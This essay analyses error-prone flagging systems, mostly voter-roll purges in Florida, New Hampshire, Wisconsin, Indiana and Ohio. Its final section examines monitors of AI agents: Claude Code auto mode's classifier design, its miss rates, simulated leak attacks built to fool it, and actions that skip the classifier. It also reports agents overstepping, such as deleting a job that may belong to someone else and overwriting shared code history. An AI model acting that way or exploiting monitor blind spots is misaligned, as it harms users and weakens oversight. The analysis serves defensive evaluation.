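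The firm, Database Technologies (DBT), suggested listing only voters whose names exactly matched a felon's. But in March 1999 Emmett Mitchell, a lawyer for the state's Division of Elections, wrote to DBT that the state wanted to "capture more names that possibly aren't matches" and let the county election supervisors decide. DBT's project manager replied that this "may supply you with false positives". The exchange appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Florida Net Too Wide in Purge of Voter Rolls*.

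According to DBT, the supervisors had asked for matches to be as exact as possible. The state instead accepted last names that were a 90% match (80% in the newspaper's account) and first and middle names in either order, so Deborah Ann matched Ann Deborah. Willie D. Whiting, a clergyman in Leon County, went to vote and learned that officials had confused him with Willie J. Whiting, a felon born two days after him. He could vote only after threatening to call a lawyer.

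DBT's staff checked 6,760 records by hand and found five errors, or fewer than one in 1,000. But the test seems to have measured whether the software followed the state's rules. If a voter's name was 90% similar to a felon's, the match would have counted as correct even if they were different people. George Bruder, a DBT vice president, made much the same distinction when he told the commission that the list contained false positives but was not inaccurate.

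### What the counties did with it

The list that reached the counties in 2000 named 57,746 voters as possible felons. An earlier version had about 8,000 more, many of whom had misdemeanours in Texas. State law required supervisors to remove everyone listed unless they determined that the information was wrong, but set no procedure for checking it.

Some supervisors refused to use the list. Theresa LePore in Palm Beach County checked a few names, found errors and decided to "err on the side of the voter". A news story reposted by the campaign group VotersUnite reported that five counties refused, including Palm Beach, Broward and Duval, three of the state's largest. The Nation reported that Washington County also refused, because its supervisor believed the purge broke federal law.

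Linda Howell, who ran elections in Madison County with one full-time employee, checked the names on an earlier list, from 1998. She told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2001) that she took the list to the court clerk's office and wrote only to people whose convictions the clerk seemed able to confirm. She also asked the state's clemency office about them, but it could tell her only who had regained their rights, not who had been convicted. One woman who hadn't answered Howell's letter came in on the day of a primary and said she had no conviction. Howell called the clerk and the state police, found that the woman was right, and restored her registration.

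Miami-Dade County mostly left the investigating to the voters. Its supervisor, David Leahy, wrote to the people listed, held hearings for them, and removed many who never responded. He told the commission that he knew the list was inaccurate and worried that he was removing people with no convictions. Nobody knows how many eligible voters lost their registrations statewide, partly because supervisors didn't have to report removals to the state.

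Miami-Dade provides the best count of errors. Of the 5,762 people on its June 1999 list, 327 appealed successfully, and officials later identified another 485 who had regained their rights or should not have been listed. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights therefore calculated an error rate of at least 14.1%. Counting only the successful appeals would have given 5.7%. The commission's text also gives a rate of 13.3% for the January 2000 list, but its table shows that this figure covers both lists. Stuart (2002) estimated in *Databases, Felons, and Voting* that probably more than 25% of the names on the statewide list for 2000 were wrong.

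A far more dramatic figure comes from Leon County, where the supervisor, Ion Sancho, supposedly confirmed only 33 of 697 names. The number has weaker support than its fame suggests. The story on VotersUnite gives 34 of 694. The commission's report gives 34 of "nearly 700", but only in a statement by two legislators citing a newspaper, not as a finding of the commission. Each version comes to about 5%. Sancho's staff could not verify the other 95% as felons, but that doesn't show they were innocent. Their cases are unresolved, like those of the 58 voters in Denton County, so the share of wrong flags in Leon County could have been anything up to 95%.

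### The hours a review takes

Sancho later gave a better-documented figure for the new felon list Florida produced in 2004. The Sun Journal (2004) reported that he told the commission three clerks had spent three weeks on the county's 850 names and finished 60. If they worked 40-hour weeks on nothing else, they spent 360 hours, or six hours per name. At that rate, the three clerks would have needed more than 42 weeks to check all 850.

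At the same pace, checking the 57,746 names from 2000 would have taken about 346,000 hours. Counties had roughly 22 weeks between early June and the election, so they would have needed nearly 400 full-time clerks. If Sancho's clerks spent only a quarter of their time on the list, about 100 full-time clerks would have been enough. Either way, the plan to let supervisors "make a final determination" required clerks whom nobody had hired.

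The state could have done some of this work itself. In December 1999 the state police checked the records of 13,190 alleged felons for $8 each. Checking all 57,746 at that price would have cost about $462,000, one-seventh of the $3.2 million that Florida paid DBT. The checks would have missed some errors, because the matches came partly from the same police database and a mistake there could appear in both.

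### Texas in 2025

Texas gave its counties much less work. Its 2,724 SAVE flags were spread across 177 counties, an average of about 15 each. Even at six hours a name, a typical county needed only about 90 hours.

The counties mainly lacked information and instructions. The state sent them the names without checking its licence agency's files, so a voter's chance of staying registered depended on whether someone in the county thought to ask the agency, as Potter County did. The state could have asked once for everyone.

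Counties also need to record what their reviews find. If Travis County had published the date and evidence for each voter it cleared, readers could tell why the number of its flagged voters with proof on file is 11 in one count and 65 in another.

### New Hampshire's investigation

New Hampshire took part in Crosscheck once, in 2017, and received 94,610 pairs of records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Officials wanted to know whether anyone had voted in two states in November 2016. The New Hampshire Secretary of State's *Interstate Voter Registration Data Crosscheck* (2018) describes how they narrowed down the pairs.

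| Reason for setting pairs aside | Pairs set aside | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded vote under one or both registrations | 90,031 | 4,579 |
| Different middle names, initials or suffixes | 3,624 | 955 |
| Other records showed two people, or no double vote | 813 | 142 |

A spreadsheet was able to do nearly all of the first two steps because the officials had settled on a precise claim, double voting, which a pair with only one recorded vote can't support. Staff then had 955 pairs to investigate instead of 94,610. At Leon County's six hours each, one clerk would need about three years for the 955 pairs, compared with more than 270 years for all 94,610.

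The staff checked the 955 against evidence that Crosscheck did not have. They looked people up in a commercial database that showed Social Security numbers, read registration forms and the paper checklists that poll workers had marked on election day, and asked officials in other states to do the same. In 612 pairs, the two people had different Social Security numbers. The checklists also revealed clerical errors. Of the people recorded as voting, 82 in New Hampshire and 83 elsewhere had no mark beside their names or had one by mistake.

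By late May 2018, about 16 months after the state extracted its data, officials had referred 51 pairs to the attorney general and were still waiting for answers about the other 91. They stressed that a referral was not an accusation, because further inquiry might show that a pair belonged to two different people.

This method could miss real cases. Officials set a pair aside when the evidence made it more likely than not that the records belonged to two people, so they would have excluded a double voter who gave different middle names in two states. Missing some cases seems reasonable when the next step is a criminal inquiry, but it means the 142 remaining pairs are not a strict upper limit on double voting.

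### How people respond to a machine's suggestion

Reviewers with time and good evidence can still defer to the software. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and gave prompts. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

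Those students were busy and had little at stake, unlike a clerk with a month to decide. But a more recent trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), found a similar effect among doctors. The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

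Frequent false alarms can instead teach people to ignore the machine. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people at a computer task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are genuine will, on average, miss three-quarters of the genuine ones.

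Rare targets are also harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

A tired reviewer might approve everything or dismiss everything, probably depending on which takes less effort, though the experiments didn't test this. In Miami-Dade, a registration was removed unless somebody found a reason to keep it, so inattention there would have led to removals.

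### Green's argument and the best reply to it

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He also argues that promising human review makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software, and that when the software fails, front-line workers are blamed instead of the people who bought or built it.

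Florida fits this description closely. Mitchell accepted more false flags because supervisors would make the final decision. When counties complained about errors, DBT's project manager told colleagues that research was the counties' duty. In 2004 an executive at Accenture, which helped build that year's list, pointed out that the company's system didn't add or remove voters. All of this was true, and it left offices like Howell's responsible for checking the matches.

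Reviewers do catch errors when they have information the software lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff, who also had the caller's account and the family's records, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. New Hampshire's staff similarly used outside evidence to clear 813 of 955 pairs. Abolishing review would have left the software's errors uncorrected.

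Green's proposal still holds despite this reply. It would require an agency to show, before using the software, that the software suits the task and that the planned oversight works. New Hampshire could probably have met that test for its investigation, but Florida could not have, as a short trial in one county would have shown.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs information that the monitor lacked. Otherwise the review is a second opinion on the same evidence, which for Florida's clerks was often a name and a birth date. The same is probably true when people review an AI monitor's flags. The reviewer who closed the account of Owen Reyes, the invented emergency planner, read more of his messages than the classifier had used. None of them mentioned his job, so asking him would have helped more than reading further.

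Before an agency sends anyone a list, it can work out the time available per case by dividing staff hours by the number of flags. If Leon County had needed to finish its 850 names in three weeks, its three clerks would have had about 25 minutes for each name, but they were taking six hours. Unless an agency in that position narrows the list with quick checks, hires more people or postpones the action, its reviewers will have to guess.

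Reviewers also need the authority to reject a single flag or a whole list. In 1998 the head of Florida's elections division, Ethel Baxter, told supervisors to let a person vote by affidavit if they had reasonable doubt about the felony record. The commission found no record of similar advice in 2000. Rejecting an entire list means ignoring the flags that are right. About 5,000 people appealed to the state police, and roughly half of them did have Florida felony convictions. Leaving that choice to supervisors also makes the outcome depend on who runs the county. Stuart found that Democratic supervisors were less likely than Republican ones to use the list. A statewide rule would be fairer. For example, it could let any county return the list if more than five names in a random sample of 100 proved wrong.

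Clearing a case must not be riskier for the reviewer than confirming it. The cost threshold from the previous section also applies to reviewers' own careers. If a clerk expects blame for leaving a felon on the roll but none for removing an eligible voter, then C1 is close to zero for the clerk, and removing people on almost any evidence is the safe choice. Florida's law gave supervisors some of this incentive. It ordered them to remove felons, while the lawyer for the state's elections commission testified that accidentally removing an eligible voter would not violate election law.

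Finally, the agency has to measure what reviewers change. A reversal rate of zero on a list with known errors shows that the review isn't working, but a healthy-looking rate can mislead too. Let p be the precision of the flags before review, r the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and s the share of right flags that they overturn by mistake. Then:

precision after review = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r))

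Suppose 700 of 1,000 flags are right. A reviewer who clears 200 at random clears about 140 right flags and 60 wrong ones, so r and s are both 20% and precision stays at 70%. Another reviewer checks the files and clears 200 wrong flags and no right ones, which raises precision to 87.5%. Since both reviewers have a reversal rate of 20%, the agency needs another way to tell them apart. It can mix in cases whose answers it already knows, or have someone re-investigate a random sample of each reviewer's decisions.

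Reversal rates should also be broken down by group, though the results can be hard to interpret. In Miami-Dade, Black residents were about 20% of the population but won 47% of the successful appeals against the June 1999 list, so they were far more exposed to wrongful flags. Yet only 4% of the Black voters on the list won an appeal, compared with nearly 10% of the white voters. The flags on white voters may have been less accurate, or white voters may have found it easier to appeal. We can't tell from the county's figures, because they omit the race of the 485 people whom officials cleared without an appeal.

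Even excellent case-by-case review finds only false flags. Florida abandoned its 2004 list after journalists discovered that it left out most felons who had identified themselves as Hispanic. Sancho's clerks could have spent all 42 weeks checking their 850 names without noticing that omission, so somebody also has to examine the list as a whole.

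## Giving notice, time and a way back

Even careful reviewers will approve some wrong flags, because often only the person flagged knows the flag is wrong. The NVRA, the 1993 federal law on voter registration, therefore requires most states to write to people who seem to have moved, and then wait years before removing those who don't reply. Wisconsin's records show how often such letters fail to correct a mistake.

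### The federal rules

Under the current text of *Title 52* of the U.S. Code, a state may cancel a registration because the voter has moved away if the voter confirms the move in writing. Without that confirmation, the state must send a notice and may cancel the registration only if the person does not reply and then does not vote up to and including the second federal general election after the notice. The notice must go by forwardable mail, include a prepaid return card, and warn that someone who neither replies nor votes will lose their registration.

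Federal general elections take place every two years, so the wait lasts about two years if the state mails the card the week before an election and nearly four if it mails the card the week after. During that time, a voter wrongly recorded as having moved can still vote at their usual polling place by affirming that they still live at their registered address. When someone moves within the same county, officials are supposed to update the address instead of cancelling the registration.

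The waiting rule covers only changes of residence. It didn't stop Texas from giving people flagged as noncitizens 30 days to prove their citizenship.

A separate rule requires states to finish any program that "systematically" removes ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. The rule applies in 44 states and Washington, D.C. During those 90 days, states may still correct individual records and remove people who ask to leave the roll, have died, or have lost the right to vote through a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. Lo (2026) explains in *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* that Congress wanted wrongly removed voters to have time to fix the mistake before the election.

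### Wisconsin's postcards

Wisconsin is exempt from the NVRA because it has long let people register at the polls on election day. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when the state removed voters it suspected of having moved, without a waiting period.

In October 2017 Wisconsin received a list of 341,855 registered voters who might have moved. It came from the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit that compares its member states' voter rolls with one another and with driver's licence and postal records. The state mailed each person a postcard at the address on the roll. 6,153 people replied that they still lived there, and the state removed the other 335,702.

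Some people Wisconsin had removed from its rolls came to vote in the February 2018 primary. The state then restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data used to flag those voters as having moved. For the April, August and November elections, it also gave polling places separate books listing suspected movers who were still unconfirmed. Anyone listed there who hadn't moved could sign the book and vote.

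These "movers poll books" also let outsiders count the mistakes. ERIC forbids its members to disclose whom it has flagged, partly because of a federal law protecting driver's licence data. Wisconsin refused to give Huber and colleagues its list, but poll books are public under state law. They requested the books from a random sample of municipalities, including all 20 of the largest, and used software to read the registration numbers of 60,145 people. They compared each person's address in the state's voter files from before and after the 2018 elections.

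| Wisconsin's suspected movers | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged by ERIC | 341,855 |
| Replied that they had not moved | 6,153 |
| Postcard came back as undeliverable | 83,743 |
| No reply | 251,959 |
| Restored by the state in early 2018 | 12,133 |
| Listed in the movers poll books (estimate) | 259,650 |
| Listed there and voted at the flagged address (estimate) | 9,745 |

The last figure combines 9,015 people who voted under their original registration number with about 730 who voted from the same address under a new number. Together they make up about 4% of the people in the books. None of them had answered the postcard, and all of them then voted from the supposedly outdated address.

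Huber and colleagues also looked separately at the suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin that year. Of these roughly 107,000 people, about 9% voted at the flagged address.

The true share of wrong flags in the books must be higher than 4%, because the researchers could confirm an address only when somebody voted. A person who had stayed in the same house but skipped all three elections looked the same in the files as one who had left the state. If only half of the people who hadn't moved turned out to vote, the true share would be about 7.5%. The 4% also leaves out the 12,133 people whom Wisconsin had already restored. The 9% probably overestimates the share for the whole list, because voters who had moved were harder to trace than voters who hadn't.

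Some people were wrongly flagged because they had registered a car at a business, a holiday home or their child's college address, and others because the licence agency and the election office had spelled the same street differently. Huber and colleagues stress that most of the people ERIC flagged had moved. They don't think states should stop using it, but they recommend treating its lists as evidence that someone might have moved.

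### What an unanswered card proves

At least 28,000 of the people on Wisconsin's list apparently hadn't moved: 6,153 replied, the state restored 12,133, and 9,745 voted at the flagged address. Only the first group returned the card, so at most 22% of the people who hadn't moved responded. The rest didn't respond, and neither did most people who had moved.

This makes silence very weak evidence of a move. Even if every mover ignored the card, a mover was only about 1.3 times as likely to be silent as someone who had stayed (1 / 0.78). If an official believes that 90% of the people on a list have moved, learning that one of them didn't reply should raise the estimated chance that this person moved from 90% to no more than about 92%.

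According to press reports cited in the study, some people took the cards for junk mail or a scam, and others never received them. A card that the Postal Service returns as undeliverable is better evidence than a missing reply, because it suggests that the person no longer gets mail at that address. Huber and colleagues suggest that officials treat people whose cards were returned differently from people who didn't reply, but Wisconsin initially removed both groups.

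### Who was wrongly listed

Among registrants in the books, 6.5% of minority registrants voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white registrants. Wisconsin doesn't record voters' race, so the researchers estimated it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Differences in turnout don't explain the gap, which also appears among suspected movers who voted under their original registration number. In that group, more than 21% of Black voters and 17% of Hispanic voters voted at the flagged address, compared with about 10% of white voters.

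People in apartments were slightly less likely than others to have been wrongly flagged. Huber and colleagues had expected apartment buildings to explain part of the difference, since flat numbers make addresses harder to compare. They suspect that frequent moves cause the difference, because someone who moves often leaves several recent addresses in official files, and the newest record may not show where they live now. They had no moving histories to test this. The difference shrank by about a third when they compared people within the same municipality, so part of it reflects where people lived.

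### Indiana's attempt to skip the notice

A 2017 Indiana law, Act 442, relied on matches from Crosscheck, the Kansas-run program. State officials gave each match points for the details that agreed and sent high-scoring matches to the counties. If a county decided that both records belonged to one person and that the other state's registration was newer, it had to cancel the Indiana registration without contacting the voter.

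In *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the law. Judge Wood (2021), in *League of Women Voters of Ind v. Holli Sullivan*, later explained that the court did not object to Indiana using Crosscheck. The state had broken the NVRA by cancelling registrations based on a match, without first hearing from the voter or sending a notice and waiting.

Indiana soon replaced the law with Act 334, which swapped Crosscheck for a nearly identical state-run program. The new law appeared to allow immediate cancellation only if the voter had authorised it while registering elsewhere. Some states ask for this permission on their registration forms, but 40 don't. But another clause required counties to treat any match forwarded by the state election office as proof of permission, even if no one had seen a signature.

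Indiana argued that the clause would be lawful whenever the state had the signed form. The appeals court replied that the new program exchanged lists of voters, not their forms, and in 2021 it held the clause invalid. It also found that the lower court's order was too broad because it blocked other parts of the law. Counties could still consider a voter's own signed request to cancel and use matches to decide which voters to write to.

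A voter's signature can confirm that a registration should be cancelled, which a match alone cannot do. In the Iowa data, about one in five people who were registered twice and voted once used the older registration. Indiana's rule would have cancelled that registration without giving them a chance to object.

### Ohio's weaker evidence and longer wait

Ohio had much less reason than Indiana to think its voters had moved, but it won in the Supreme Court in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018). It sent notices to people who hadn't voted for two years, and removed them if they didn't reply and didn't vote for another four. The challengers pointed out that the NVRA forbids removing people for failing to vote.

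The court upheld Ohio's process by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the law forbids removing voters solely for failing to vote. Ohio also relied on the unanswered notice, as Congress had expressly allowed. In Alito's view, the judges had no authority to decide whether missing elections was good evidence that a voter had moved.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent used Ohio's own figures to argue that an unanswered notice was poor evidence that a voter had moved. In 2012 the state sent about 1.5 million notices. Some 60,000 people replied that they had moved, 235,000 replied that they hadn't, and more than a million didn't reply. About 80% of those who answered said they hadn't moved. That percentage can't be applied to the people who didn't answer, since movers may have been less likely to receive or return the card. But the replies show that Ohio sent notices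 to at least 235,000 people who hadn't moved.

Ohio's best defence is that a voter could prevent removal by casting one ballot in six years or returning a prepaid card. That is a far better chance to correct a mistake than Indiana offered. It still puts the burden on people who vote rarely, and the Wisconsin study suggests that many of them will ignore the card.

Indiana lost despite having better evidence because the NVRA mainly regulates what a state does after it flags someone. A state that starts with a poor list can still follow every step the law requires, so compliance doesn't show that its flags are accurate.

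### Does the 90-day ban protect people flagged as noncitizens?

In *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, the Supreme Court is considering whether states may run mass removals of suspected noncitizens from voter rolls in the last 90 days before an election. The case concerns an Arizona law that authorises such removals. An appeals court ruled against Arizona in 2025, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 8 December 2026. Lo reported that a decision was unlikely before 2027.

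The Republican side argues that the ban covers programs to remove "ineligible voters", and so doesn't cover noncitizens, who were never voters. NPR's *Supreme Court heads toward possibly dismantling another federal voting law* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts compared a noncitizen to a football fan who runs onto the field and catches a pass. Nobody would call the fan an ineligible receiver, Roberts said, because the fan isn't a receiver. Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio also argue that their removals are individual rather than systematic.

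The voting rights groups reply that Congress wrote the ban to cover "any program" of systematic removal. Congress listed exceptions for deaths, convictions and voters' own requests, but none for citizenship. Danielle Lang, who argued for some of the groups, told the justices that systematic programs "often lead to the removal of eligible voters". Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that for more than three decades the Justice Department had read the law as allowing only individual removals of noncitizens in this period. The department has now changed sides, and the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Republican National Committee, Petitioner v. Mi Familia Vota, et al* (2026) lists the federal government as supporting the Republicans.

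Roberts and four other conservative justices seemed to favour the Republican argument, while Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the existing rule. News From The States' *Key US Supreme Court justices seem sympathetic to GOP arguments* (2026) describes the hearing similarly. Questions at a hearing don't always predict the result.

Whether or not Roberts's comparison is a sound reading of the statute, it assumes that officials can already tell who is a noncitizen. A state running a mass data match is still trying to find out, and the citizens it flags by mistake most need the 90 days. The Republicans make a stronger practical point, that a state would have to wait until after the election to use a bulk check to remove noncitizens who register during those 90 days. But the state could still investigate them individually, or check their applications before adding them to the roll.

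Alabama's 2024 list was both late and inaccurate. In August, 84 days before the general election, Alabama announced that it was making 3,251 registrations inactive because the federal government had once issued those people noncitizen identification numbers. A state official later testified that about 2,000 of them were properly registered citizens. At least 60% of the flags were wrong, for much the same reason that SAVE would wrongly flag Marta Silva, the hypothetical voter with an outdated Social Security record. A federal judge stopped the program in October.

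Virginia's program survived a similar challenge. On the first day of the 90-day period in 2024, the state's governor ordered daily removals of people who could not verify their citizenship to its licence agency. Federal judges found that the program probably broke the NVRA, and one ordered the state to restore about 1,600 people to the rolls. Less than a week before the election, the Supreme Court let the removals stand without explaining why. Lo reports that eligible voters were among those removed. The parties settled in 2026, and a new governor ordered the state to finish such programs before the 90 days begin.

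During the December argument, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that Texas had flagged 98,000 registered voters as noncitizens but later confirmed only about 80. She was apparently referring to the 2019 list, which Texas abandoned with most cases unresolved, so the others may not all have been citizens.

### Designing the notice and the way back

A notice should tell people which record caused the flag. "Our records suggest that you may have moved" gives a Wisconsin voter little to check. "You registered a car at 12 Lake Road in June" would let the owner of a holiday home see the mistake immediately, and would look less like a scam. If a reason contains private information, officials can mask part of it, as banks do with account numbers.

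One postcard is rarely enough. If each attempt independently drew a reply from 22% of the people who hadn't moved, four would get replies from 63% of them (1 − 0.78⁴). In practice the attempts aren't independent. Someone who throws away one postcard will probably throw away the next, so a phone call, text message or email is likely to add more than another card. Huber and colleagues recommend repeated contact, clearer wording and methods other than the post.

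Officials should also consider where a letter will go. Ruth Palmer, the invented voter from the first section, never saw her notice because the Postal Service forwarded it to her son's flat. Forwarding helps people who have moved, but it misdirects the letter when the change-of-address record is wrong. A second letter to her old address, marked "do not forward", would have reached her.

The deadline should depend on when the harm becomes permanent, as the 90-day ban does. Thirty days to find a naturalization certificate may be enough in January of an election year, but in October the same deadline could keep someone from voting, especially if they have to order a replacement. An agency can work backwards from the election, allowing time for the letter to arrive, the person to get documents and staff to review them. If too little time remains, the agency should leave the registration in place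 until after the election unless it has strong evidence that the particular person is ineligible.

Some people will miss every message, so they need a way to fix the mistake when they try to vote. The NVRA lets suspected movers do this by affirming their address at the polls. Wisconsin had both its special poll books and election-day registration. Virginia also let people register on election day and cast provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. Such fallbacks make a wrongful removal less harmful, but they take time and require the person to turn up. Someone who has received a letter saying that they aren't registered may stay at home. Officials may also stop sending election information to inactive voters, who are most likely to need it.

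Correcting the voter roll may not be enough either. Alabama sent the names on its list to the attorney general for possible criminal investigation, so restoring a citizen's registration would leave a false accusation in another office's files. Any agency that shares a flag should record who received it, send each recipient the correction, and ask them to confirm that they have acted on it. It should also correct the source record or store the reason for the reversal. Otherwise the car registered at Lake Road will produce the same flag the next time the state runs its comparison.

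## Monitors that stop or restrict AI agents

When a monitor wrongly stops an AI agent, the agent usually tries another method or its user loses some time, whereas a voter wrongly removed from the rolls may lose their vote. Failing to stop a harmful action can be far worse, because agents can delete databases, publish confidential files or break into other organisations' computers. A developer therefore has good reason to stop an agent on weaker evidence than an election official should need to remove a voter, as long as the stop is easy to reverse.

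Developers have published error rates for some of these monitors. No published study seems to have tested whether procedures that prevent mistakes on voter rolls also work for agents, so any advice drawn from voter rolls is an inference.

### How Claude Code decides what to block

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which software makes most of these decisions. The agent can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review and undo the edits. A classifier judges almost everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

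The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same evidence again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but leaves out the agent's explanations, since a persuasive but wrong explanation could sway it. Anthropic also leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

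The decision to block an agent's action depends on two claims: that the action is dangerous and that the user didn't authorise it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Like some officials who used Crosscheck, the agent treated similar names as proof of identity.

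In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but incorrectly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. It would make sense to test the detection of danger and of consent separately, as Goel and colleagues did with duplicate registrations and double votes, because a single miss rate doesn't show that the classifier is good at one and poor at the other.

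### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Innocent actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

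The second stage removed about 95% of the false flags, but it also let through more than twice as many of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or because it was flagged later. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that went unnoticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

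The table doesn't give the precision of the blocks, which also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. By the precision formula, about 17% of blocks would be correct if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, but only about 2% if it were one in 10,000. No election official should cancel registrations from a list with 2% precision. Blocking commands at that precision is still worthwhile, though, if letting a dangerous one through is more than about 48 times as bad as making the agent retry a harmless one. Losing a company's main database is easily that bad.

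Better data improved the classifier, as it had improved SAVE. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into real records of agents' work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The same upload can be routine or a serious leak depending on where it goes. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to fool the classifier, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

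Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in an outside test built from 128 ambiguous server-management scenarios. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the test concentrated on situations where the user's permission was unclear. But agents made many of the risky changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier, so a test of the classifier alone would miss them. Users need to know the miss rate of the whole system, including the actions it never checks.

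### How false flags accumulate

States compared their voter rolls through Crosscheck once a year, whereas a monitor may check an agent hundreds of times in an afternoon. If f is the false alarm rate per action and n is the number of actions checked, then:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of being wrongly stopped at least once.

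| False alarm rate per action | 50 actions | 500 actions | 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

At Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 500 checked actions would average two false alarms. For 95% of such tasks to finish without one, the rate would have to be about one in 10,000. As agents take on longer tasks, a monitor with the same error rate per action will interrupt more of them.

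The formula assumes that false flags are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent whose job is to delete old files will keep issuing commands that look destructive. If false flags averaged 0.1% of actions but always came in groups of five, only about 10% of 500-action tasks would have any, but each of those would have at least five. Developers should therefore measure how many whole tasks a monitor disrupts, as well as its error rate per action.

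The harm also depends on what the software does after a flag. If every flag ended the task, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action would wrongly end about two in five 500-action tasks. Claude Code blocks only the flagged action, and Anthropic argues that this makes false flags tolerable because each usually leads to only one retry.

Some false flags will disrupt work more than others. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends. A retry is often similar to the action just blocked, so one false flag can make another more likely. If the classifier wrongly blocked half of all retries, one false flag in four would lead to three in a row. If errors were instead independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that three given harmless actions would all be blocked would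 be about one in 16 million.

The number of blocks doesn't show how many were correct. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions and checked 26 actions per session, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if no agent did anything dangerous. Gusto's false alarm rate may be lower, but somebody would have to investigate a random sample of the blocks to find out.

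### What users do when the software asks them

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission, but most of the requests are probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

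Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the researchers knew the correct decision. The testers used Claude Code on a programming task, and the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

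Having the testers check what auto mode allowed would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053). If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. The experiment also doesn't show how well people do when they have time to investigate a few serious cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. New Hampshire's staff, who used outside evidence to review 955 pairs of voter records, had much better conditions than someone clicking through 50 requests in the middle of a project.

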